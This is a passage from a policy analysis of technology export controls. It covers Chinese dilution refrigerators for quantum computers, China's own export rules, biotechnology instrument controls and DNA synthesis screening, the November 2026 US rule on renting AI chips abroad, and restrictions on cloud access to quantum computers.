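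Private and state investors have since added much more. Origin Quantum alone raised nearly 3 billion yuan in June 2026, according to the reporters 郑 and 程 (2026) in *资本赋能 技术突围*. At the 2023 price, that would buy 500 to 750 foreign refrigerators. A company with that much money would need a lot of cooling equipment under any export policy, and it would probably have ordered some from Chinese makers anyway.

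The 2024 American rule added no entry for lasers, so they offer a rough comparison with dilution refrigerators. The Chinese company PreciLasers still became a serious competitor to Western makers, which suggests that Chinese industrial policy can produce a good quantum supplier without much help from foreign controls. But this is only one company, and lasers have more customers than dilution refrigerators do.

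The purchasing records of Chinese laboratories would be a better test. Laboratories on the Entity List lost access to most American goods in 2021 or 2024, while others could still buy smaller refrigerators abroad. If both groups switched to Chinese models at the same rate, price, service or government pressure probably explains the change. If the listed laboratories switched much sooner, and mainly for machines above the threshold, the controls caused the change. Until someone makes that comparison, Vidal Bustamante's view seems the most reasonable. She told ChinaTalk that China might have built its own refrigerators anyway, but that the controls made it start sooner.

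### Why a chip process is harder to copy

Chinese companies learned to make refrigerators in about five years, but they have not done the same with leading chips, even though their government has spent far more on chips.

Part of the answer is that the two products tolerate failure differently. A refrigerator maker can test each pump, valve and heat exchanger separately, replace the bad ones and try again. A chip factory has to get a long series of steps right on the same wafer, and can't take the chip apart to repair a mistake. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. Only

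0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37 percent

of the chips will work. At 99.99 percent per step, the share rises to 90 percent. A newcomer that is almost as good as TSMC at every step can therefore be much worse at making chips, and finding the faulty steps takes years of production.

The customers differ too. Physicists who buy a refrigerator know how it works, can put up with an awkward machine and may help improve it, which a company buying a million phone chips can't do. Few refrigerators are needed, and a maker can sustain a business by building 20 good ones a year, whereas a leading chip factory must produce enormous volumes to pay for its equipment.

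Refrigerator makers can also draw on related industries. CSSC Pengli already made about 1,000 coolers a year for other uses, mostly of a simpler type. By contrast, a Chinese chipmaker that wants an EUV machine has to recreate its mirrors and light source as well. One researcher in China told Huber that a few clever PhDs could produce a competitive substitute for most quantum components within a few years, and contrasted this with EUV.

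That view is too optimistic for some components. PostQuantum found no commercial Chinese supplier of the best amplifiers for reading out qubits. A company that can copy today's refrigerators also may not be able to build the ones that million-qubit machines will need. Liangyi is aiming for more than 3,000 microwatts of cooling and 1,800 signal lines in each machine. Nobody has an established design at the largest scale, so Chinese makers may have less catching up to do there than they did with ordinary refrigerators.

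### Too early or too late

Sam Howell, then a researcher at CNAS, argued in May 2023 that it was too soon for export controls on quantum computing. Developers were pursuing at least 12 modalities, and nobody knew whether the one that succeeded would need a dilution refrigerator. Controls could also hurt American start-ups that had little revenue, and cut American scientists off from good Chinese research. The United States and China were each other's main partners in quantum science, and ending the collaboration would leave the American government knowing less about what China was doing.

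Howell was open to controls later. She proposed that the government first map the supply chain, decide what it wanted to achieve and watch for signs that controls had become worthwhile. Those signs included a definitive American lead, Chinese efforts to commercialise quantum technology or dominate the market, and the Chinese military's use of the technology.

Later developments support her worry about modalities. Huber counted nearly 30 Chinese quantum computer companies by mid-2026 and described a boom in neutral-atom machines, which don't need dilution refrigerators. But her conditions would have been a poor guide to when to control refrigerators. When she wrote, the Anhui team had already reached 8.5 mK and QuantumCTek was starting deliveries. A government that waited for Chinese firms to commercialise the technology would have imposed controls only when those firms no longer needed its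 exports.

The case for imposing controls early therefore depends on whether China would have built its own refrigerators without them. If so, Western leverage was shrinking every year, and governments lost little by using it early. If the controls caused China to build them, waiting would have preserved that leverage until a Chinese company needed thousands of refrigerators, which none does yet.

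The United States' approach was hard to defend on either view. BIS began its review in 2018. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said publicly that he would bet on further quantum controls. The rule appeared almost two years later. China thus had six years' warning, during which it could still buy foreign refrigerators, study them and fund replacements. The United States could have denied China more machines by deciding sooner, or given its planners less reason to hurry by keeping quiet. Acting quickly or secretly would have been difficult, though, because the United States needed Finland and Britain to act as well.

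### China's own export controls

China also restricts exports, through two systems. One covers dual-use items, under a law passed in 2020. A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the law defines these items much as American law does. The other system is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. Trivium's *Rethinking Technology Export Controls* describes the dual-use controls as Beijing's usual means of retaliation and the catalogue as fairly routine industrial policy.

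Huber found that China's quantum controls were mostly limited to licences for quantum cryptography and cryogenic components. Cryptography is an obvious choice, since China leads in quantum communication and the United States also controls quantum cryptography. The cryogenic controls are more surprising, because China was importing cryogenic refrigerators until recently. They could let Beijing influence where the new Chinese makers sell, although Origin's plans for Russia and Iran suggest that Beijing isn't trying to keep the technology in China.

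China's strongest leverage over Western quantum companies comes from minerals. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it added five more, including holmium, europium and ytterbium, and claimed authority over some goods made abroad, as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. A summit in Busan later that month brought a temporary reprieve.

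Holmium is a greater concern than ytterbium because a shortage could delay the production of pulse tubes for Western refrigerators. PostQuantum treats ytterbium as a serious weakness because some trapped-ion computers use it for their qubits. But each qubit is a single atom, so a laboratory could store a lifetime's supply in a small jar, and IonQ has moved to barium.

Besides minerals, China restricts some of the know-how that Western countries could use to mine and refine more of their own. In July 2025 it revised the gallium entry in its list of restricted technologies to cover methods of extracting the metal, which is used in many lasers, during aluminium production. It also added several entries on lithium, according to CSET's translation of the changes. A country that loses access to Chinese gallium may therefore be unable to license the Chinese process for making its own.

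China's latest measures do not extend this approach to quantum technology. In October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It also announced new dual-use controls that month on drones, tunnelling machines and dredgers.

Researchers at four Chinese state-affiliated institutes have proposed a stricter way to choose what goes in the catalogue. According to Trivium's summary, China should restrict a technology only if it passes three tests: it is important and China leads in it; it is mature and buyers can't easily get it elsewhere; and restricting it would hurt China less than its rivals. Thin-film lithium niobate might pass, at least until Japan or the United States expands production. Dilution refrigerators would fail, because China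 doesn't lead in them and buyers can get them from Bluefors. Western controls on ordinary dilution refrigerators are also getting weaker by the second test, because Chinese laboratories can increasingly buy them at home.

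## Biotechnology: controlled instruments and screened DNA orders

Chinese companies took about five years to learn to make dilution refrigerators. Many tools of modern biology are cheaper and simpler, and thousands of laboratories already own them. The people governments want to stop may also belong to a small group with no state support. Governments therefore use both export controls and synthesis screening. Export controls require licences for certain instruments, as they do for chips and quantum equipment. Synthesis screening checks orders for synthetic DNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger, but allows nearly all sales.

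### Who supplies what

DNA is a chain of four chemical units, called bases or nucleotides. A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a supplier, which builds the chain from chemical reagents and ships it. The standard method adds one base at a time, and any addition can fail. If each succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, 37 percent of 200-base strands come out complete (0.995²⁰⁰), but fewer than 1 percent of 1,000-base strands do. Making long DNA accurately therefore takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control, which keeps many small firms out of the market.

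IFP, a Washington think tank, in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. A third are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. (The paper's writers work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds some of the safeguards they recommend.)

| Step | Suppliers | China's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene-length DNA | About 200 companies | A third of them |
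| Short DNA strands | Up to five times as many | Several large makers |
| Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory | A young market with few machines in use | Small so far |
| Sequencers, which read DNA | Illumina, an American company, has long led | MGI is a strong rival |
| Reagents and basic equipment | Very many | Large |
| Contract research and manufacturing | Large firms in several countries | The WuXi companies are among the largest |

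Synthetic DNA has two hundred suppliers, far too many for a choke point like the one ASML's lithography machines create. IFP calls it a choke point because it is a promising place for a safeguard. IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 possible places, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA, few people can make long DNA at home, and the sequence ordered often reveals what the buyer wants to make, whereas a pipette could be used in any experiment.

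Nobody could use this choke point to deny DNA to China, which has more gene suppliers than any other country.

### Refusing to buy

American drug companies depend heavily on Chinese contractors. In a 2024 survey of 124 companies by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, 79 percent had at least one contract with a Chinese manufacturer. The companies expected switching manufacturers could take up to eight years.

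Congress responded with the BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from hiring contractors that would use them for the federal work. Earlier drafts named five companies, among them WuXi AppTec, MGI and the sequencing company BGI. The final text names none and leaves the list to the Office of Management and Budget, which has until 18 December 2026 to publish it. Drug companies can still hire a listed contractor for private work, so they have a reason to find other suppliers but don't have to switch immediately.

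China has used its own market in a similar way. In February 2025, as new American tariffs took effect, it put Illumina on its "unreliable entity list", and a month later it barred the company from exporting sequencers to China. After the Busan summit that autumn, it agreed to suspend retaliation of this kind. China could manage without these imports because its laboratories could buy sequencers from MGI, a Chinese company.

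China also controls biological samples and data. Revised rules from November 2026 require government approval to send human genetic material abroad and forbid foreign organisations from collecting it in China, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management*. These controls, too, are hard to enforce. In 2025, customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a ring that had smuggled more than 100,000 blood samples out of the country.

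### The Australia Group

Export controls on biology are much older than those on quantum computers. Australia, 14 other countries and the European Commission founded the Australia Group in 1985, after the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, and write them into their own laws. The equipment includes fermenters, freeze-dryers and aerosol-testing chambers. The Public Health Agency of Canada says members should refuse a licence when they are concerned that the goods might be used in a chemical or biological weapons programme.

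Neither Russia nor China belongs to the group, which makes agreement easier than in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2021 members added software for DNA synthesisers to the group's controls through a "silence procedure", under which a proposal passes unless a member objects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2021) put the change into US law within five months of the meeting that approved it.

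Peptide synthesisers, which make short protein chains, were controlled next. The United States adopted that control in December 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). CM Trade Law reports that the EU followed in November 2025, in the same update that added controls on quantum computers. The EU listed peptide synthesisers in an ordinary entry instead of the 500 series because the Australia Group had already agreed to control them.

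The group's guidelines also contain a rule against undercutting. If one member has refused a sale, another should consult it before approving an essentially identical one. A similar rule for quantum equipment might have led the British and Finnish governments to talk before Bluefors supplied the Beijing academy's refrigerators.

Biological control thresholds can be as awkward as quantum ones. One version of the Australia Group list covers automated DNA synthesisers designed to make continuous strands of more than 1,500 bases "with error rates less than 5% in a single run". It doesn't specify whether the 5 percent refers to bases or whole strands. If it refers to bases, a 1,500-base strand could contain 75 errors, which would ruin most genes. If it refers to strands, the limit is about one wrong base in 29,000. The two readings differ by a factor of nearly 1,500, and a manufacturer would need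 official guidance to know which applied.

### Controlling instruments to control data

The United States went beyond the Australia Group's controls on 16 January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025). The rule moved two kinds of instrument into a new, stricter entry, 3A069, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Address National Security Risks* explains.

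One controlled instrument is the high-parameter flow cytometer. It sends cells past lasers one at a time and records the light each cell gives off. More detectors let it measure more properties of the same cell. PolicyRisk's *Feds Crack Down on Lab Equipment Over Bioweapon Fears* gives the threshold as 26 detectors or channels, or a design made specifically for full-spectrum analysis. The other is a type of mass spectrometer for "top-down" protein analysis, which weighs proteins whole instead of cutting them up first.

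BIS was concerned that the two instruments, neither of which makes a pathogen, are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", and that certain countries want to exploit such technology for military advantage, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025). Data are hard to control once they exist, so BIS is trying to limit who can produce them.

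The control is weakened because Chinese laboratories can keep using the instruments they already have and data that others publish. Like the 34-qubit threshold in the quantum rule, the 26-detector threshold is easy for officials to check, but nothing in particular becomes dangerous at that number. The control is more likely to slow the collection of new data than to prevent a known weapon.

### What happens to a DNA order

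Synthesis screening starts from the assumption that the sale will go ahead. A typical order goes through these steps.

1. A researcher sends the supplier a sequence, together with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The US framework of 2024 had suppliers check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Its replacement of November 2026 covers every order of 50 nucleotides or more.
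3. A gene for a fluorescent protein, say, matches nothing of concern, and the supplier can make it. If the software finds a match, specialists decide whether it matters, since some matching sequences pose no known risk.
4. The supplier checks the customer. Staff may look at publications, the institution and lists of people under sanctions.
5. The supplier fills the order, delays it or rejects it.
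6. If a concern remains, the supplier reports it to the authorities. Under the new US policy, the screening service must also report flagged orders directly.
7. The supplier keeps the records, for at least eight years under the new policy, so that investigators can trace an order later.

An official decides whether to license an export before the goods leave, whereas the decision on a DNA order falls to a private company, usually as part of its normal business. The government sees only the orders that cause concern. An order that crosses a border may need both a licence and screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) warns that the two systems work poorly together because export controls rely on fixed lists of agents and sequences.

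Checking DNA sequences is cheap, and some of the software is free, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. On a typical gene order of $70 to $210, the human check would add 7 to 20 percent and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. Checking regular customers costs even less because the supplier doesn't have to start from scratch with each order.

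### The rules in December 2026

American screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it from software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s to nonbinding federal guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened, but relied on the suppliers' own statements that they did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the policy revised or replaced within 90 days.

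The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening services and test them with mock orders. New benchtop synthesisers must block any job that a verified service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

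The policy applies only to federally funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to.

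Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to private buyers. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which opens in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the text then, because unfinished bills lapse.

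The industry mostly supports mandatory screening, which is unusual. Companies that screen bear a cost that competitors can avoid, and a law would remove that disadvantage. In June 2026, scientists, technology executives and former officials also called for a mandate in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

| Place | Measure | Whom it would bind | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Federally funded buyers, and through them their suppliers | Phasing in until October 2027 |
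| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers, including those with only private customers | Before Congress |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| Britain | Screening guidance of 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | In use |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
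| China | No national rule | – | BGI and some others screen voluntarily |

The European proposal is the broadest of these. Mehta and Hopkins report that fines could reach 5 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and that member states would audit suppliers according to risk. Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority but has not yet passed a law requiring it.

American rules also influence suppliers abroad, because American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. Mehta and Hopkins think domestic rules could plausibly reduce risk in about half of all orders worldwide. That seems optimistic under the November policy, which covers only federally funded buyers, and nothing requires their suppliers to screen other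 customers.

### How often screening works

Public measurements of DNA order screening show poor results. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. They also cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that screening should have stopped. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group that has promoted screening for more than a decade.

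The figure of 69 probably understates how many suppliers screen, because some may do so without advertising it. The test result is harder to dismiss. IFP says that specialists hotly debated the study's method, but that several unpublished studies support its general conclusion. IFP's writers took part in one of them and reviewed evidence from two others. They want 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, compared with two out of 38, or about 5 percent, in the study.

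In a study published in Science in October 2025, screening software also missed some sequences in computer-based tests, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers didn't show that the sequences would have been dangerous, and screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared. Because the software needs such fixes, a supplier's certificate becomes less reliable as it ages.

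There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so suppliers can reasonably ask what they are paying to prevent. A British cost–benefit analysis cited by IFP found that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for each £1 spent, mostly by lowering the risk of pandemics. That ratio depends on the probability of an event with no known precedent, so it is better evidence that screening is cheap than that the return would be exactly £3.50.

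### Why partial screening can still help

It is tempting to think that a single careless supplier makes all the others' checks pointless. IFP disagrees, and a simplified version of its model shows when it is right. Suppose a dangerous buyer can't tell which suppliers screen. The chance that the buyer eventually succeeds is

P = (1 − ce) ÷ (1 − ce(1 − s))

where c is the share of suppliers that screen, e is the chance that screening catches the order, and s is the chance that getting caught ends the attempt, through an arrest or because the buyer gives up. Take e as 90 percent and s as 50 percent.

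| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves very little, but raising it from 80 to 100 percent achieves a great deal. IFP's fuller model shows the same general pattern, and also accounts for people who won't order at all if they fear an investigation. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

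The comparison depends on secrecy, so IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen orders. The November policy may weaken that secrecy, since every federally funded laboratory has to know which suppliers have a certificate. A law covering all suppliers would avoid the problem.

The buyer's chance of success also depends heavily on s. At 80 percent coverage, the chance is 28 percent if getting caught always ends the attempt, and 80 percent if it ends the attempt only one time in ten. A refusal that nobody reports therefore does much less to stop a buyer than one that leads to an investigation.

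This is also why customer checks work better against small groups than against states. A government's purchasing agents can keep trying, and no foreign police force can arrest the government behind them. When s is zero, the formula gives a 100 percent chance of eventual success if screening has any gap. Partial coverage can therefore do little more than delay a state, and export controls on China have the same problem.

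Screening DNA orders also has limits against small groups. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) accept that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is starting work on other points of control, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and collections of live pathogens. They report finding nobody who works full-time on the security of benchtop synthesisers.

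### Is quantum technology more like biotechnology than chips?

Zachary Yerushalmi told ChinaTalk that he thinks about quantum technology by comparing it to biotechnology. People trying to cure cancer pursue small molecules, antibodies and engineered immune cells, all for roughly the same purpose. Quantum developers likewise pursue several approaches. The host, Jordan Schneider, described the chip industry as having consolidated around a handful of companies that are all working in basically the same direction.

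The comparison between quantum technology and biotechnology describes research well. Both fields turn difficult science into products through many small companies, most of which will probably fail, and a government that bets on one approach may choose badly. Yerushalmi's point was mainly about policy and finance, where people have decades of experience with biotechnology but very little with quantum technology.

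Biotechnology is a less reliable guide to controls on quantum computing. Most approaches in biotechnology need synthetic DNA, so a rule about DNA orders covers a large part of the field. AI has a similar shared input in its processors, but quantum computing does not have one.

| | AI chips | Biotechnology | Quantum computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared input | Advanced processors | Synthetic DNA | None with few suppliers |
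| What an order reveals | How much computing power the buyer wants | Often what the buyer wants to make | Which modality the buyer uses |
| Main target of the rules | States | States and small groups | States |
| China's position | Buyer and growing producer | Largest group of gene suppliers | Growing producer, and leader in some materials |

Quantum technology may also come to resemble biotechnology less. Cancer is many diseases, so dozens of treatments can succeed side by side, whereas a single type of quantum computer might come to dominate, as silicon chips did. Chris Miller, another of the hosts, compared the field with computing in 1945, and Yerushalmi thought it might be at an even earlier stage. If one type does dominate and its supply chain stabilizes, controls on AI chips will become the better guide for quantum controls. Vidal Bustamante doubts that the first type to succeed would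 secure that position, because a rival type could follow with a cheaper machine.

Some biotechnology controls would transfer to quantum technology even if AI chips are the better comparison. Mock orders are probably the most useful. Officials could use them to test whether sellers of refrigerators and lasers notice a false customer, as NIST will do with DNA suppliers, rather than assume that a written policy works. Customer checks would also be affordable, since a $1,000 check would add less than 0.2 percent to the price of a $550,000 refrigerator. These checks would be most useful for goods just below a control threshold, which can often be exported without any official reviewing the buyer.

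The strongest reason for screening DNA customers doesn't apply to quantum hardware, because a small group can't build a codebreaking computer from mail-order parts. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* proposes adding synthesis screening to the agenda of talks between the two governments, since both would suffer in a pandemic and neither has a strong reason to object. They have much less to agree on in quantum computing, where controls are meant to hold China back.

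A DNA supplier can also read the sequence a customer orders, while a company that sells a refrigerator or a laser for a quantum computer learns very little about the calculations the computer will run. The closest equivalent to a DNA sequence is the program a customer sends to a quantum computer, and only the machine's operator can inspect it.

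## Cloud access, software and people

Export controls mostly apply when goods cross a border. But a customer can rent time on a computer without importing it, and a physicist can learn to build one by working in a laboratory that does. Chinese AI companies have rented computing power abroad on a large scale, and in November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to the data centres that serve them. Most users of quantum computers also reach them over the internet, but no comparable rule covers those machines.

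### Renting chips abroad

Since October 2023, a company has needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The rule didn't make clear whether this covered chips that a Malaysian data centre bought and rented to a Chinese company. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies therefore built data centres in Southeast Asia and rented the chips in them to Chinese customers.

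ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. They supplied a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The estimates come from a model that ChinaTalk calls illustrative. In April, it had estimated that rented chips supplied more than a third of China's total AI computing power.

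The new rule took effect on 19 November. It applies to data centres outside the United States that provide a total of more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s.

1. Before selling advanced chips to a foreign data centre, the seller must find out who the centre's customers are and who owns or controls them.
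2. If the seller knows that the centre exceeds the limit, or will exceed it, the seller needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.
3. If the centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping.
4. A centre that already has its chips needs permission if it later rents out enough of them to exceed the limit. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer.
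5. Some operators that already provide this much computing power must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for superintelligence, is the US government's term for AI.)

Suppose a data centre in Spain has 2,000 H200s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If a second Chinese company rents another 300, the total rises to 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence even though it hasn't bought any new chips.

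BIS also says that its 2023 rule already covered sales to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Under this reading, a centre with only 900 chips could have needed a licence to receive them if it planned to rent 500 to one Chinese company. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they broke the rule as it now interprets it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this reinterpretation "regulatory prestidigitation".

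The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule unless the bill is enacted.

Two gaps could also weaken the rule. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, since chips installed there haven't been exported, so a Chinese company could rent them in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. DayOne, which runs the two largest Malaysian sites that ChinaTalk examined, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a short-form video platform, probably ByteDance. The exemption requires a report to BIS, according to Holland & Knight, but officials still have to check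 that chips reserved for ranking videos aren't used to train a language model.

### What the rule has done so far

By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, so most of the evidence is companies' plans. Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents computing power to train its models and prefers foreign providers, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its usual schedule would put K4 in about January 2027, but one of the sources thought K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

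In response, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Advanced chips sent to those countries now need a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newest chips in an Indonesian data centre and has been looking for computing power in Europe.

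Delays also come from American companies' efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. These efforts contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5, which Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had planned to release in November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such efforts affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on rented computing matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models.

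How much the rule slows China will depend on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops delays China's supply of computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping more than half of the rented computing power. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter than the delay in computing power.

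Enforcement may be difficult because Chinese companies have also obtained computing power through intermediaries, and because the Commerce Department may not be fully committed. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale interprets this announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

### Who can log in to a quantum computer

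American export law places few restrictions on companies that offer quantum computing over the internet. IonQ's *Global Export Compliance* (2025) states that two of its machines, Forte Enterprise and Tempo, can generally be exported without a licence, and that providing cloud access is not an export-controlled activity. IonQ cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. This reading benefits IonQ, but it seems correct, since the November rule made an exception only for AI chips.

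Sanctions law is stricter. In September 2022 the US Treasury banned the export of quantum computing services to Russia, according to Global Trade Alert's *Imposition of export ban on quantum computing services to Russia*. The United States can therefore restrict quantum cloud access, and it did so for Russia two years before BIS set its thresholds for quantum computers.

Providers have their own restrictions. IBM's *Upcoming updates to Open Plan access and terms* (2023) announced that the company would close its free plan to people located or ordinarily resident in 37 countries and territories. The list included China, Russia and Iran, but also Ukraine, Vietnam and Qatar. The restriction depended on where users lived, so a Chinese citizen studying in Munich could still sign up. The AI rule depends on where the customer and its parent company are headquartered, so it is harder to avoid by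 opening an office abroad.

Open Quantum's *Export Compliance* describes a typical light check. The American platform, which sells time on other companies' quantum computers, asks new users for their country and whether they are an individual, a student or academic, or an organisation. It then compares each account with the US government's list of restricted parties, and an employee reviews possible matches. Open Quantum says it needs no other screening information from the user. BIS now expects foreign data centres to tell chip sellers who owns their AI customers, which they couldn't do with so little information.

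### Why the AI rule would fit quantum computers badly

BIS couldn't adapt the November rule to quantum computers just by replacing TPP with qubits. The rule applies to chips sent abroad, whereas American quantum companies keep many of their cloud machines in the United States. A similar rule wouldn't cover a Chinese user who logs in to a computer in New York. The November rule also depends on the chips already being controlled, but the leading 2025 quantum computers examined earlier fall below the thresholds in their own control entry.

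The Remote Access Security Act would be a better basis. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items covered by its export regulations. Those items include quantum computers, even ones that can be shipped without a licence. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

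A government would also have far fewer quantum computers to watch. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent computing power equal to 1.2 million H100s, enough for nearly 1,600 clusters of the size at which the AI rule starts. A quantum rule that started at the US government's 2028 target of 100,000 hard operations would probably cover no machine in use today. IBM's experiment performed 438. A few companies will probably own the first machines that reach the target, and officials could ask each company directly about its customers.

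### What an operator can learn from a job

The operator of a quantum computer can usually see more of a customer's work than the operator of an AI data centre can. An AI customer may rent whole servers and run its own software, so the data centre's operator knows how much power the chips draw but may not know what they are calculating. A quantum customer normally sends a circuit, which is a list of operations on particular qubits. The operator's software has to read this list to turn it into laser or microwave pulses.

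This could help with a problem that hardware controls can't solve, since, as noted earlier, no performance limit can allow useful chemistry while blocking codebreaking. But the two kinds of program look different. A chemistry program contains numbers that describe how electrons interact. A program that attacks an RSA key does arithmetic with a large number that is part of the public key, and a straightforward version contains values calculated from that number. An operator could recognise the arithmetic and perhaps identify the key.

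A codebreaking job would also be conspicuous. It needs about 700 million operations, which would take 19 hours on a machine that performs 10,000 of them a second. The customer couldn't spread a single run across many small machines, as AI developers can with some of their work.

A determined customer could still disguise the program by rewriting the arithmetic in an unusual form. Physicists have also devised "blind" protocols that hide everything about a calculation except its approximate size, but most require the operator to cooperate, and the operator could refuse. Honest customers also have reason to object to inspection. A drug company might want to keep secret which molecule it is studying, even if only software reads the circuit.

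Inspecting the jobs users submit would achieve little on today's quantum computers because none can break the encryption keys used to protect valuable data. Foreign users are more likely to gain practice with algorithms and error correction, and a circuit that tests an error-correcting code looks the same whether the user wants to design drugs or break encryption. For now, a provider can learn more from the customer's identity than from the job.

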